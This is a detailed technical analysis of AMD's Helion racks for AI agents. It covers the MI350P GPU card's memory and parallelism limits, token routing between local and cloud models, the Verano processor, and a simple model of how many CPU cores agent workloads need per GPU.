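102.4 terabits per second divided among 128 processors is exactly 800 gigabits per second each, a common speed for fast Ethernet ports. Each processor in the CPU-only rack may therefore have an 800-gigabit connection, which the 9996 could support, but the division alone doesn't confirm it. Server processors connect to network cards through PCIe, and 16 lanes of Gen 6, the version that Venice uses, carry about 1,000 gigabits per second in each direction. The 9996 has enough lanes whether it has 96, as AMD's product page lists, or 128, the number StorageReview gives for processors of this type.

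But a single switch chip, Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, also has a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second, enough for 128 ports at 800 gigabits per second each. The match with Helion's 128 processors may be a coincidence.

The switch chip seems the more likely explanation. The all-in-one rack has at most 16 GPUs, which are also PCIe cards. Even with 16 lanes of Gen 6 each, together they could send only about 16 terabits per second, a sixth of the figure. The rack's CPU servers would add some traffic, but probably not enough to account for the rest.

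Agents would also struggle to use 800 gigabits per second on every processor. That is 100 gigabytes per second, enough for one connection to carry more than 100,000 prompts of 100,000 tokens every second. Copying container images and large data sets takes more capacity, though rarely for all the processors at the same time. If the figure does describe a switch, it is the most traffic that switch can carry, and each node's connection could be much slower. A buyer comparing two Helion racks would need to know the number and speed of the network ports on each node.

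## What does the all-in-one enterprise rack contain?

According to Gibson, the all-in-one rack has three kinds of node: EPYC CPU nodes, GPU nodes with Instinct MI350P cards, and general-purpose compute nodes. AMD hasn't said how many of each a rack holds, or how much memory and storage they have. It also hasn't explained how the general-purpose nodes differ from the CPU nodes. Both presumably use EPYC processors, so the difference is probably in the work they do. AMD says partners can match agent execution, model inference and supporting compute to each customer's needs, and those three jobs fit the three kinds of node.

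Suppose a company uses an agent to settle disputes over invoices. The agent program and any scripts the model writes would run on a CPU node, the model on a GPU node, and the order database on a general-purpose node. The company could instead keep the database on its existing servers and let the agent reach it over the network, so some buyers may want few or no general-purpose nodes.

Each GPU node also needs at least one host CPU. AMD allows up to eight MI350P cards in a server, so 16 cards need at least two servers. A manufacturer could also spread them over four servers with four cards each.

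### The MI350P card

The MI350P is a GPU on a card that plugs into a standard PCIe slot. AMD lists it as 267 millimeters long and two slots wide, with 144 gigabytes of HBM3E, the generation of memory before the HBM4 in Helios. The GPU can read that memory at up to 4 terabytes per second. The card has no fans, so the server's fans push air through it. It draws up to 600 watts, and an operator can limit it to 450.

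In most respects the card is half of an MI350X, the module that AMD sells for larger AI servers. AMD lists the MI350X with 256 compute units, 288 gigabytes of memory and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, all exactly twice the MI350P's figures. But the card can draw more than half as much power. An MI350X draws up to 1,000 watts, so eight of them need up to 8 kilowatts, while 16 cards with the same total memory need up to 9.6. At the 450-watt limit the 16 cards would need only 7.2 kilowatts, but they would presumably run more slowly under heavy load.

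Although it draws more power, the GPU fits ordinary air-cooled servers, and AMD's brochure promises "no rack redesigns". A company that needs a few GPUs may therefore be better off adding cards to its existing servers, if they have free slots and enough power. The Helion rack makes more sense for a company that also needs many new CPU cores, or that wants one supplier to assemble and support the whole system.

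According to NAND Research, AMD claims that the card delivers up to 4.2 times as many tokens per second per dollar as NVIDIA's H200 NVL when both run the Llama 3.3 70B model. AMD did the testing, and the H200 is from an older generation than the GPUs in NVIDIA's DGX B300. The result also depends on the prices AMD assumed for both cards.

### Where the 74 petaflops come from

No single rack in AMD's examples has both the 32,768 cores and the 74 petaflops (74 million billion operations per second) listed for Helion in the title of Udinmwen's article. The cores are in the CPU-only rack, and the petaflops almost certainly come from the 16 GPUs in the all-in-one rack.

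A GPU calculates faster and needs less memory when it uses fewer bits for each number, but the numbers are less precise. The formats whose names begin with MX, for "microscaling", recover some of that precision by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. The table shows AMD's peak speeds in petaflops and the lower "delivered" speeds that StorageReview lists.

| Format | Bits per number | Peak, one card | Peak, 16 cards | Delivered, one card |
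|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 4 | 4.6 | 73.6 | 2.30 |
| MXFP6 | 6 | 4.6 | 73.6 | 1.80 |
| MXFP8 | 8 | 2.3 | 36.8 | 1.33 |
| FP8 | 8 | 2.3 | 36.8 | 1.53 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1.15 | 18.4 | 0.71 |

Sixteen times 4.6 is 73.6, which rounds to 74, so the figure fits four-bit or six-bit numbers. It also fits eight-bit numbers with structured sparsity, which skips half of the multiplications when the model's parameters contain zeros in a fixed pattern. AMD lists 4.6 petaflops for that case too. Four-bit numbers are the most likely, because AMD's advertising for the card emphasizes its four-bit speed.

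StorageReview's figures for delivered speed probably come from AMD, since StorageReview had not yet tested the card and its four-bit figure matches AMD's estimate of 2,299 teraflops. At that rate, 16 cards would reach about 37 petaflops, half the advertised number, and four-bit arithmetic would be only 1.5 times as fast as FP8 rather than twice as fast.

Even the delivered compute speed matters mainly for prefill, because memory speed limits how fast the model writes its reply. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, the GPU must read about 10 gigabytes per token, which takes 2.5 milliseconds at 4 terabytes per second. One agent could therefore get at most about 400 tokens per second from a card, however many petaflops it has. The GPU also has to read the agent's KV cache, so the real rate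 would be lower.

### How many agents fit in the GPU memory?

The 16 cards have 2,304 gigabytes of memory in total, about a thirteenth of what a Helios rack has but plenty for a medium-sized model. The eight-bit version of Qwen3.5-122B is a realistic example, since AMD (2026) uses it in the developer guide *Deploying vLLM Semantic Router on AMD Developer Cloud*.

The model's weights fill 122 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. At 4 bits they fill 61 gigabytes, or about 65 with the scale factors. Either version fits on one card, so an operator could put a copy on each of the 16 cards.

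The rest of the memory is available for KV caches, whose size depends on the model's design. As a rough stand-in, the table uses the 96 KiB per token that Jaiswal and colleagues reported for a smaller Qwen model, or 9.8 gigabytes for a context of 100,000 tokens. The table leaves out the scale factors and the software's working memory.

| | 8 bits per parameter | 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
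| Weights of one copy | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| Left on each card | 22 GB | 83 GB |
| Left on all 16 cards | 352 GB | 1,328 GB |
| Contexts of 100,000 tokens per card | 2 | 8 |
| Contexts of 100,000 tokens per rack | 32 | 128 |

Going from 8 bits per parameter to 4 quadruples the number of contexts that fit, because the 8-bit weights leave so little memory free. Other uses of memory also affect the 8-bit version more. If the software needs 10 gigabytes for temporary results, each card can hold only one long context at 8 bits instead of two.

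An operator can fit more agents by storing the keys and values at 8 bits instead of 16, as AMD does in its guide. This would roughly double the numbers in the last two rows, though the lower precision may affect the model's answers. The server can also move the caches of waiting agents to main memory. At the card's top transfer speed of about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, a 9.8-gigabyte context takes at least 0.15 seconds to move out and as long to return. These delays are short for an agent that is waiting minutes for a test suite to finish.

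Fierce Network reports a claim from AMD's July event that one MI350P supports models with up to 260 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes 130 gigabytes. This fits on one card, but the remaining 14 gigabytes are enough for only one context of 100,000 tokens. At 8 bits, the model would need two cards. A trillion-parameter model would need at least four cards even at 4 bits.

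### Splitting a model across cards

The MI350P's weak point is the connection between cards. An MI350X module has seven direct links to other GPUs, each carrying 144 gigabytes per second, in addition to its PCIe link. An MI350P has only the PCIe link, which carries 128 gigabytes per second in both directions combined. Cards in the same server exchange all data over this link, and cards in different servers also use the network.

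The 16 MI350P cards have almost exactly the same total memory and peak four-bit compute as one of AMD's eight-module MI350X boards, which AMD lists at 2.3 terabytes and 73.8 petaflops. But the eight modules can work on one large model much more effectively than the 16 cards can.

Two common ways to split a model are tensor parallelism and pipeline parallelism. In tensor parallelism, every card holds part of every layer. The cards work on the same token at once and typically have to combine their results twice per layer. In pipeline parallelism, each card holds several complete layers and passes its result to the next card.

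Tensor parallelism needs fast links between cards. If a model with 48 layers represents each token as 4,096 16-bit numbers and is split over eight cards, the cards have to combine about 8 kilobytes of results 96 times per token. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, this comes to 79 gigabytes, and with the usual method each card has to send about 1.75 times that amount. The exchange alone takes at least 2.2 seconds over PCIe, compared with less than 0.3 seconds over the seven direct links of an MI350X.

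The cards exchange very little data when the model writes its reply, but each exchange has a fixed delay. If this delay is 20 microseconds, 96 exchanges add about 2 milliseconds to every token. Splitting Qwen3.5-122B over eight cards would reduce the time to read its parameters from 2.5 milliseconds to 0.3, but the exchanges would add back nearly all of the time saved. The real delay varies with the server and software, so an operator would have to measure it.

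Pipeline parallelism works much better over slow links because each card sends only one result per token to the next card, about 8 kilobytes in this example. It doesn't speed up a single agent's replies, since each token still passes through all the layers in order. The cards also sit idle unless several requests are in the pipeline at once. That may not be a problem for a company with dozens of active agents.

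Splitting a model across two cards can make sense even if it fits on one. If two cards share one eight-bit copy of Qwen3.5-122B, the pair has 166 gigabytes left for KV caches, enough for 16 long contexts. Eight such pairs hold 128 contexts, four times as many as 16 cards with a separate eight-bit copy each. The four-bit version also reaches 128 with one copy per card. Operators of the all-in-one rack will probably run several copies of medium-sized models on one or two cards each, and send requests that need a much larger model elsewhere.

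### What the token router does

AMD includes a token router in the rack, which Thomas describes as a way for enterprises to use frontier models in the cloud alongside open models running in the rack. A frontier model is one of the most capable available, and usually only its developer and a few cloud companies can run it. The router works with different inference backends, the programs that run the models, according to 李 in *最高支持3.2万个CPU核心！AMD推出Helion智能体AI机架，兼顾纯CPU与GPU混合配置*, published by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

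AMD does not appear to have said which software the router uses, how the router chooses a model or which node it runs on. The software might be vLLM Semantic Router, a free program connected with the widely used open-source inference engine vLLM. vLLM (2025) describes months of joint work with AMD to run this program on AMD's GPUs. The software might also come from Spectro Cloud, which supplies the routing for AMD Instinct Coder, a server for coding agents that AMD announced with Supermicro. Or each Helion manufacturer might choose its own routing software.

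AMD's guide explains how vLLM Semantic Router handles a request, and other routers that read the prompt probably follow a similar sequence.

1. An agent program sends its prompt to the router instead of directly to a model.
2. The router extracts signals from the text, such as keywords, language, subject, length and apparent complexity. It can also compare the prompt's meaning with that of sample prompts.
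3. It combines the signals into broader labels. A prompt might count as simple, as needing careful reasoning or as needing a check of its facts.
4. The operator's rules turn the labels into a choice. A rule can keep any prompt with personal data or private code on a local model, whatever its difficulty. For other prompts, the rules can reserve the expensive models for hard work.
5. The router forwards the prompt to the chosen model and returns the reply to the agent program. It also records which rule applied, so the operator can check the choice later.

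In *Getting started with the vLLM Semantic Router project's Athena release* (Nuland, 2026), a question about the capital of France goes to a free local model, while a request for a proof by induction goes to a powerful model in the cloud. In AMD's guide, a request to debug a Python error goes to the cheapest tier and a legal analysis of a contract goes to the most expensive one. All the tiers in AMD's demonstration lead to the same Qwen model under different names, and the prices are deliberately exaggerated, so the demonstration shows how the router sorts requests but doesn't measure savings or quality.

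Agents make the privacy rule harder to apply. Once an agent has read a confidential file, every later prompt in the task includes that text, so the router has to keep the rest of the task on a local model. A router that checked only the newest message could send the file to the cloud along with a harmless question.

### Does routing save money?

AMD piloted routing in its own IT department, running open-weight models on EPYC processors and MI350P cards. John Hampton, who runs AMD's technical sales to enterprises, said the pilot cut the company's token bill by 43% and made responses 2.9 times as fast, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD targets tokenomics challenge as enterprise AI deployments scale beyond experimentation* (2026). SiliconANGLE's video service was a paid media partner of the event where he spoke. Fierce Network reports that Dan McNamara gave the same saving and said the faster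 responses applied to requests handled locally.

This is the most relevant result for Helion because it used the same GPU, but AMD released too little detail to judge it. It is unclear from either account whether the 43% saving accounts for the cost of servers, electricity and staff. If it doesn't, a company that spends $1 million a year on cloud tokens would have to pay for these out of the $430,000 it saved. AMD also didn't report the quality of the local models' answers. If they were worse, the time employees spent correcting them would have offset some of the saving.

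AMD and its partners make a larger claim for Instinct Coder, saying it can reduce the token costs of AI coding by up to 70%, according to StorageReview's *AMD Instinct Coder Puts 8 MI325X GPUs Behind Local AI Coding*. AMD's materials apply the same 70% to total cost of ownership, which also includes the hardware. StorageReview notes that nobody has independently verified either claim.

AMD's partners rate Instinct Coder for up to 50 developers, 30 of them at the same time. Its eight GPUs have 2,048 gigabytes of memory in total, slightly less than the 16 cards in an all-in-one Helion rack. A Helion rack running the same model might serve a similar number of people, or fewer if the slower links between its cards become a bottleneck.

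A published benchmark of vLLM Semantic Router measures quality, but for a different kind of routing. Red Hat, the software company where the router's development began, had it turn the reasoning mode of a single model, Qwen3 30B, on or off for each question. In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more tokens. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Accuracy on complex tasks rose by 10.2%, while token use fell by 48.5% and response time by 47.1%.

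The result suggests that a router can recognize which questions need more work. It doesn't show how much quality a company loses by sending easy requests to a weaker model, because the same model handled every question. The test also used multiple-choice questions, each a single request with a clear subject, whereas a coding agent may send hundreds of prompts that depend on earlier steps.

### How routing can fail

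The most obvious failure is misjudging how hard a request is. "Fix the failing test" looks simple, but the fault may be anywhere in a large program. Small drops in accuracy also add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task without an error about 61% of the time, compared with 36% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time. Agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, so the real gap may be smaller, but repairs take extra tokens and CPU time.

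Some operators might try the cheap local model first and use the expensive cloud model only if the local one fails. If an attempt costs *c* on the local model and *C* in the cloud, and the local model fails with probability *p*, the average cost is *c* + *pC*. When the local attempt costs a tenth as much and fails 30% of the time, the average is 40% of the cloud price. There is no saving if the local model fails 90% of the time or more. This method also needs a reliable way to detect failure. A test suite can provide one for code, but a contract summary may have no equivalent.

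Switching models mid-task also adds cost because one model cannot use another's KV cache. If the router moves an agent with a 100,000-token context to another model, that model has to process the whole context, and a cloud provider will usually charge the full input price for it. An agent that switches back and forth could easily cost more than one that uses the expensive model throughout.

The same problem arises inside the rack when several cards run copies of one model. An agent's next request should go to the card that already holds its cache, unless that card is so busy that rebuilding the cache on another card would be faster. A router for agents therefore has to track where each conversation's cache is stored as well as what the prompt contains. It may be more efficient to choose a model once at the start of a task and change it only if the agent gets stuck.

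## What is the Verano processor, and where does it fit?

Verano is a server processor that AMD plans to release in the second half of 2027 as the EPYC 9006 LP. It has the same cores as Venice, the processor in the CPU-only Helion rack, but uses a different kind of memory and has faster links to GPUs. AMD intends it mainly as a host CPU for GPU servers. *AMD 차세대 서버 CPU에 LPDDR5X…저전력 D램 수요 확대* (박, 2026) reports that AMD first showed the physical chip at the October summit.

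### What AMD has disclosed

Reports from the summit give only a few specifications. *Novas CPUs AMD EPYC Verano apostam em LPDDR5X e até 192 núcleos* (Giannotti, 2026) lists up to 192 cores, 384 threads and LPDDR5X memory. AMD had earlier given the core count as 72, so 박 wrote that the final configuration still needed confirmation.

Both numbers turned out to be right. AMD gave more details of the EPYC 9006 family in early November at AMD In Depth, a Las Vegas event described in *AMD EPYC 9006 Venice Unveiled* (Chiappetta, 2026). Verano has six working compute dies, compared with eight in Venice. One version has 12 standard Zen 6 cores on each die, for a total of 72, and the other has 32 compact Zen 6c cores on each, for a total of 192. The package also holds two "mechanical" dies with no working cores.

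AMD does not appear to have published a full data sheet for Verano. Most of the detailed figures come from slides that the hardware news site Wccftech reproduced in November. TecStudio's *AMD EPYC Verano terá até 192 núcleos e memória LPDDR5X para servidores* (2026) is based on those slides. ServerNews' *Процессоры EPYC Verano 9006 LP для суперчипов AMD выйдут в следующем году* (2026) gives the same figures and credits AMD's website. AMD could still change the figures before Verano's release, which is months away.

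The platform's name, SB1, first leaked when the cooler maker Dynatron listed a model called SB1-4U-ACTIVE, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *AMD Verano* (2026). On the day of the summit, Wedelek (2026) still wrote in *AMD prezentuje procesory EPYC Verano dla AI* that Verano would use SP8, the smaller of the two Venice sockets. AMD used the name SB1 in its November slides, so the leak was right about the platform. If SB1 is also a separate socket, as the leak suggested, manufacturers will need new circuit boards for Verano.

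According to the slides, the SB1 platform supports up to 500 watts for computing, though particular Verano models may need less.

### What "LP" means

AMD does not explain in its public descriptions what the "LP" in EPYC 9006 LP stands for. It describes the processor as "leveraging LPDDR memory", so "LP" most likely refers to the memory, where it means "low-power".

At 500 watts, the 192-core version would use 2.6 watts per core, slightly more than the 2.3 watts of the 256-core EPYC 9996, and the 72-core version would use almost 7. Reading "LP" as "low-power processor" would therefore be misleading. A buyer who wants many cores for little electricity would do better with the EPYC 9956, the 400-watt Venice model, which uses 1.6 watts per core.

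### Zen 6 and Zen 6c cores

A compact core runs the same programs as a standard one, but AMD packs the core's circuits more tightly, which saves area and limits the clock speed. When AMD introduced Zen 4c, its first compact core, technology chief Mark Papermaster said it had the "identical functionality of Zen 4 at about half of the core area", according to SemiAnalysis.

AMD does not appear to have published the equivalent ratio for Zen 6c. Wccftech estimates that a die with 32 Zen 6c cores covers about 155 square millimeters. That is 4.8 square millimeters per core, including the cache, compared with its estimate of 5.3 for Zen 5c, the previous compact core. AMD therefore seems to have reduced the combined area of the core and its cache while doubling the cache's capacity.

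The maximum clock speed is 5.3 gigahertz for Zen 6, 29% higher than the 4.1 gigahertz for Zen 6c. Both have 4 megabytes of level 3 cache per core. ServerNews reports that Verano's cores do the same amount of work per clock cycle as Venice's. A single program will therefore run at about the same speed on either processor if the core type and clock speed are the same and memory doesn't limit it.

The compact core suits agents that spend their time searching files, waiting for a database or running small tests. If an operator has 192 such agents ready to run, each can have its own core on a Verano with Zen 6c cores, while on the 72-core version they have to take turns. At their maximum clocks, the 192 cores would complete about twice as many clock cycles as the 72. The real advantage would be smaller, because the 192 cores share the same power limit as the 72.

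The standard core is better when an agent has to wait for one long thread. A test that takes 60 seconds at 5.3 gigahertz takes about 78 at 4.1 if the clock is the only limit. The agent's KV cache sits unused for the extra 18 seconds. The last step of compiling a large program, which joins the pieces, often runs mostly on one core, so it also takes longer at the lower clock speed.

Feeding GPUs also favors fast cores, because a short delay on one host CPU core can leave several GPUs idle. Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Verano and Venice-X Zen 6 CPUs Will Target AI* notes that some coordination work is hard to spread over many cores. The 72-core version is therefore better suited to be the host CPU.

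AMD doesn't seem to have explained why it also offers 192 cores. One possible reason is that an operator could run sandboxes on the GPU server itself and need fewer CPU racks beside it. Some buyers may prefer that to the separate racks AMD is promoting with Helion.

Neither core type gives an agent much more cache. A task that searches a large index in memory might benefit from Venice-X, a version of Venice with extra cache dies that AMD plans to ship in the second half of 2027. According to XPU.pub, Venice-X has 1,152 megabytes of cache for 96 cores, or 12 megabytes per core, three times as much per core as either version of Verano.

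### What low-power memory changes

Phone and laptop manufacturers usually solder LPDDR memory to the circuit board. Verano uses LPDDR on SOCAMM2 modules, which are small and replaceable, making the memory practical in servers. NVIDIA's Vera processor also uses these modules.

The table compares both versions of Verano with the largest Venice processor. It assumes the Venice server has one 128-gigabyte module on each channel.

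| | Verano, Zen 6 | Verano, Zen 6c | Venice, EPYC 9996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 72 | 192 | 256 |
| Maximum clock | 5.3 GHz | 4.1 GHz | 4.1 GHz |
| Level 3 cache | 288 MB | 768 MB | 1,024 MB |
| Memory | LPDDR5X | LPDDR5X | DDR5 or MRDIMM |
| Channels | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.8 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s with DDR5, 1.6 with MRDIMMs |
| Bandwidth per core | 11.4 GB/s | 4.3 GB/s | 4.0 or 6.4 GB/s |
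| Memory capacity | up to 1.5 TB | up to 1.5 TB | 2 TB |
| Capacity per core | 21 GB | 8 GB | 8 GB |
| Processor power | up to 500 W | up to 500 W | 600 W |

AMD says LPDDR5X uses 30% to 40% less power than DDR5 modules or MRDIMMs of similar bandwidth, according to ServerNews. If the DDR5 modules for one processor draw 150 watts, LPDDR5X would save 45 to 60 watts, only about a tenth of what the processor itself may draw. Across 128 processors, the saving would be about 6 to 8 kilowatts.

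Verano has 24 memory channels, more than Venice, but its bandwidth is lower, at 0.8 terabytes per second. At 8.533 billion transfers per second on each channel, that total implies that each transfer carries 4 bytes, half as much as on Venice. The 72-core version still has plenty of bandwidth per core. The 192-core version has slightly more per core than a Venice server with ordinary memory modules, but a third less than one with MRDIMMs. The difference would probably not affect file searches or short test runs, but it might affect a large in-memory database.

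**Capacity.** Wccftech's *AMD EPYC Verano CPUs Will Support LPDDR5X SOCAMM2 Memory* reports that Micron makes 256-gigabyte SOCAMM2 modules. Six of them would make up Verano's 1.5 terabytes. That capacity is enough for most sandboxes, even when 192 cores share it. On a GPU server, the same memory could also hold the KV caches of waiting agents. If nothing else used the memory, it would hold about 150 contexts of 100,000 tokens, at the 9.8 gigabytes per context assumed earlier.

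LPDDR memory is usually soldered to the board, so when it fails, a technician has to replace the whole board, including an expensive processor. Verano's SOCAMM2 modules can be replaced individually, which avoids this problem but gives Verano no advantage over Venice, whose DDR5 modules are just as replaceable. If Verano does use six large modules, one module failure would also remove a sixth of the memory, compared with a sixteenth on a Venice server with one module per channel.

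SOCAMM2 modules lie flat, while DDR5 modules stand upright in rows. Overclock3D's *AMD confirms SOCAMM2 memory support for 2027 EPYC “Verano” CPUs* reports AMD's claim that the flat layout improves airflow and simplifies the cold plates, the metal blocks through which coolant flows. This is probably most useful in crowded, liquid-cooled GPU trays.

### The link to the GPUs

Verano can communicate with GPUs over xGMI, AMD's own connection between chips, at up to 112 gigabits per second. Wedelek and Digital Citizen both give this number without saying whether it applies to one lane or the whole connection. It is almost certainly the speed of a single lane, because a whole connection at that speed would carry only about a ninth as much as 16 lanes of PCIe Gen 6.

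Sixteen xGMI lanes would carry about 224 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 128 for PCIe Gen 6. Moving a 9.8-gigabyte KV cache from main memory to a GPU would take at least 0.04 seconds over xGMI, compared with 0.08 over PCIe. If four GPUs each had 16 lanes and loaded caches at the same time, they could request almost 900 gigabytes per second, slightly more than Verano's memory can supply.

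### From a GPU rack in 2025 to the EPYC 9006 family

AMD announced Verano in 2025 together with Venice. TechRadar's *Here is a glimpse of the absurdly powerful AI rack* describes a rack planned for 2027 with Verano CPUs and 144 Instinct MI500 GPUs, twice as many as Helios has. In November 2025, AMD still described Verano as the CPU for its 2027 GPU rack, alongside the MI500.

Verano is a variant of Venice for GPU servers, not the next generation after it. Wccftech initially thought it could be either an improved Zen 6 chip or the first Zen 7 chip. AMD later called it a sixth-generation EPYC, the same generation as Venice, which made Zen 6 likely. In July 2026, AMD named it EPYC 9006 LP and gave its clock speed as "up to 5GHz".

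Since July, AMD has raised Verano's maximum clock to 5.3 gigahertz and added the 192-core version. Verano is still planned for 2027, and its main purpose hasn't changed. AMD's July slides (2026) list Verano among the host CPUs and the 256-core Venice among the sandbox CPUs. The reports of the xGMI link still pair Verano with the MI500.

### Is Verano part of Helion?

AMD showed Verano and Helion at the same event. However, the CPU-only rack's 32,768 cores cannot all come from the larger Verano processor, which has 192 cores, because 32,768 is not a multiple of 192. A rack with 128 of these processors would have 24,576 cores, a quarter fewer than AMD advertises. AMD also gave November 2026 as the date for the first Helion racks, long before Verano's planned release.

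A more direct connection between Verano and Helion appeared in November, when TecStudio and ServerNews reported that AMD lists Helion as an example of the AI host nodes that the SB1 platform supports. This suggests that AMD plans to use Verano in a future version of Helion, but neither report describes a configuration or gives a date.

The name Helion could also be a mistake for Helios. AMD's July description of host CPUs uses Helios as its example, and a GPU rack fits Verano's purpose much better than a CPU-only one. Since both outlets give the name Helion, any mistake was probably in AMD's own material.

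If AMD does mean Helion, Verano would most plausibly be the host CPU in the GPU nodes of the all-in-one rack. It has 96 PCIe lanes, enough to give five MI350P cards and a network card 16 lanes each. But the MI350P connects only through PCIe, so the GPU nodes would get Verano's low-power memory but not benefit from its faster xGMI link.

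## Does it pay to run agents apart from GPU inference?

An operator whose agents need more CPU cores can add them to the GPU servers, which the 192-core Verano might allow, or buy separate racks such as Helion. Separate racks pay for themselves if they let the GPUs finish enough extra work to cover the cost of the added processors, power and network equipment. That depends mostly on how much CPU time the agents use per second of GPU time, which varies greatly between kinds of agent.

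### What the analysts expect

Thomas reports in Network World that analysts think separating agents from inference could make better use of the accelerators, but that network traffic between the two may complicate deployment and reduce the savings. Charlie Dai, principal analyst at Forrester, calls the separation an opportunity for data center operators.

Kanishka Chauhan of Gartner doesn't see Helion as a fundamental change in how companies design AI applications. Coding agents that run on a laptop and call a model over the internet already run apart from GPU inference. An operator can therefore run agents on any CPU servers with enough cores and memory, so Helion has to compete with those servers on density, power and price.

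Lian Jye Su of Omdia expects the number of accelerators per CPU to fall from 16 to 4 and then 1. With 256-core processors, that would raise the number of cores per accelerator from 16 to 64 and then 256. A Helios rack would need 54 more CPUs to have one for each GPU. A full CPU-only Helion rack has 128 CPUs, enough for two Helios racks with 20 left over.

Counting chips can be misleading, though, because some CPUs have several times as many cores as others. NVIDIA's DGX GB300 has one CPU for every two GPUs and Helios has one for every four, but Helios could have up to 64 CPU cores per GPU, compared with 36 in the DGX GB300.

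Some operators already have far more CPU cores per GPU than any of these ratios suggest. *SwarmX* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a production cluster for agents with nearly 1,000 GPUs and about a million CPU cores, although it also gives the number of cores as several million. Even the lower number is about 1,000 cores per GPU. At that ratio, one Helios rack would need two full Helion racks. But the cluster also runs some models on CPUs, and its core count doesn't show how many of the cores are busy.

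### A simple model

Suppose a task needs *g* GPU-seconds and *c* core-seconds. A GPU-second is one GPU working for one second, and a core-second is one core working for one second. A system with *G* GPUs and *C* cores can then complete at most this many tasks per second:

throughput = the lesser of *G*/*g* and *C*/*c*

If *G*/*g* is smaller than *C*/*c*, the GPUs set the limit and adding cores doesn't raise it. The GPUs are idle part of the time if *C*/*c* is smaller.

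A Helios rack with the largest Venice processors has 72 GPUs and 4,608 cores. If each task needs half a GPU-second, the GPUs can handle 144 tasks per second. The table shows the results for different amounts of CPU work. The last column assumes the 96-core host CPUs mentioned earlier for a Helios tray, which would give the rack only 1,728 cores. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Core-seconds per task | Cores needed for 144 tasks per second | Tasks per second with 4,608 cores | Tasks per second with 1,728 cores |
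|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,880 | 144 | 86 |
| 32 | 4,608 | 144 | 54 |
| 100 | 14,400 | 46 | 17 |

At 20 core-seconds per task, the rack with 4,608 cores has enough. At 100, it is short by 9,792 cores, or 30% of the cores in a full Helion CPU rack, and its GPUs can run at only about a third of capacity. The host CPUs also have to feed the GPUs, so the agents never get all 4,608 cores. If feeding the GPUs took more than about 37% of the cores, the rack would run short even at 20 core-seconds per task.

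When the shortage is real, extra cores are a good investment. Supplying the missing 9,792 cores would take 39 EPYC 9996 processors, which cost about $580,000 at list price and would draw about 37 kilowatts at the 940 watts per processor estimated earlier. According to Data Center Frontier, Schneider Electric's data center design allows 246 kilowatts for each Helios rack. The operator would therefore use about 15% more power to complete three times as many tasks. Reaching 144 tasks per second with Helios racks alone would take more than two additional racks and over 500 kilowatts.

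If the tasks need only 20 core-seconds, the same 39 processors add nothing. The benefit depends on the ratio of *c* to *g*. With 4,608 cores, the limit is 64 core-seconds per GPU-second, and with 1,728 cores it is 24. A GPU that is twice as fast halves *g* and so doubles the number of cores needed to keep it busy.

### How much CPU time does a task need?

*CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* helps estimate *c* for command-line work. The Brown University researchers recorded a model's replies for 39 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of programming and system administration jobs, and replayed them on an Intel desktop processor so that the agent made the same tool calls each time. With a single core at 4.5 gigahertz, tasks spent a median of 11 seconds and a mean of 25 seconds on the CPU side. One core can supply at most one core-second per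 second, so *c* was at most 25 on average.

The true number is probably lower. With eight cores, raising the clock from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz reduced the mean only from 28 seconds to 23. If part of that time shrinks in proportion to the clock and the rest is fixed, only about 5 of the 24 seconds at 4.5 gigahertz depend on the clock. Much of the fixed time could be spent waiting for downloads, disks and timers, and another agent could use the core during those waits. *c* would then be between 5 and 25 for these tasks, so 20 is a more realistic average than 100. About one task in 20 took more than 90 seconds, but the number of cores an operator needs depends on the average.

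*g* is harder to estimate because it depends on the model and the GPU. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* reports a test in which an NVIDIA H200 processed about 29,000 tokens per second while handling 256 requests at once. At that speed, an agent that adds 2,000 tokens in each of 50 steps needs about 3.4 GPU-seconds. Seventy-two such GPUs could complete 21 of these tasks per second. At 25 core-seconds each, the tasks would need about 530 CPU cores, well within the capacity of even the smaller Helios host CPUs.

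The GPUs in Helios are much faster than an H200, which lowers *g*, but companies will often run much larger models on them, which raises it. An operator who serves a small model to coding agents may well run out of CPU cores, while one who serves a very large model may never need a CPU rack.

### Measured shares of agents' time

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution: A CPU-Centric Perspective* measured five kinds of agent. The work comes from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Intel, which sells server CPUs. One test system paired a 64-core Intel Xeon with an NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000, and the other paired a 72-core NVIDIA Grace with the faster H200. Both have about as many CPU cores per GPU as the maximum possible in Helios. The table shows the tools' share of the total time.

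| Agent's work | Tool | Xeon and RTX Pro 6000 | Grace and H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, with large molecules | Computing the shapes of molecules | 85% | 88% |
| Questions about documents | Searching a 115 GB collection | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Questions answered from the web | Summarizing pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Coding | Running commands and Python | 25–38% | up to 65% |
| Mathematics | Calling an online calculator | about 12% | about 23% |

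Coding is the clearest example of how a faster GPU can make the CPU the slower part. The model finished sooner on the H200, so running code took a larger share of the time. Extra CPU cores would do little for the mathematics agent because its tool runs on someone else's computers.

An agent might spend 80% of its time on a tool that uses only one of a server's 64 cores, so a large share of time doesn't prove that the server needs more cores. The researchers therefore also ran many tasks at once. When they doubled the web tasks from 64 to 128, summarizing a page took about twice as long, while the model's response time hardly changed. There were more summaries to run than cores, so the GPU had to wait for work.

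Better scheduling solved part of this problem without new hardware. At 13 web requests per second, limiting the Grace system to 64 tasks at a time instead of 256 raised its throughput by a factor of 1.7. An operator who sees idle GPUs and overloaded CPUs should probably try such a limit before buying a rack.

These tests used models with at most 32 billion parameters. A larger model would usually take longer to reply, so the tools' share of the total time would fall.

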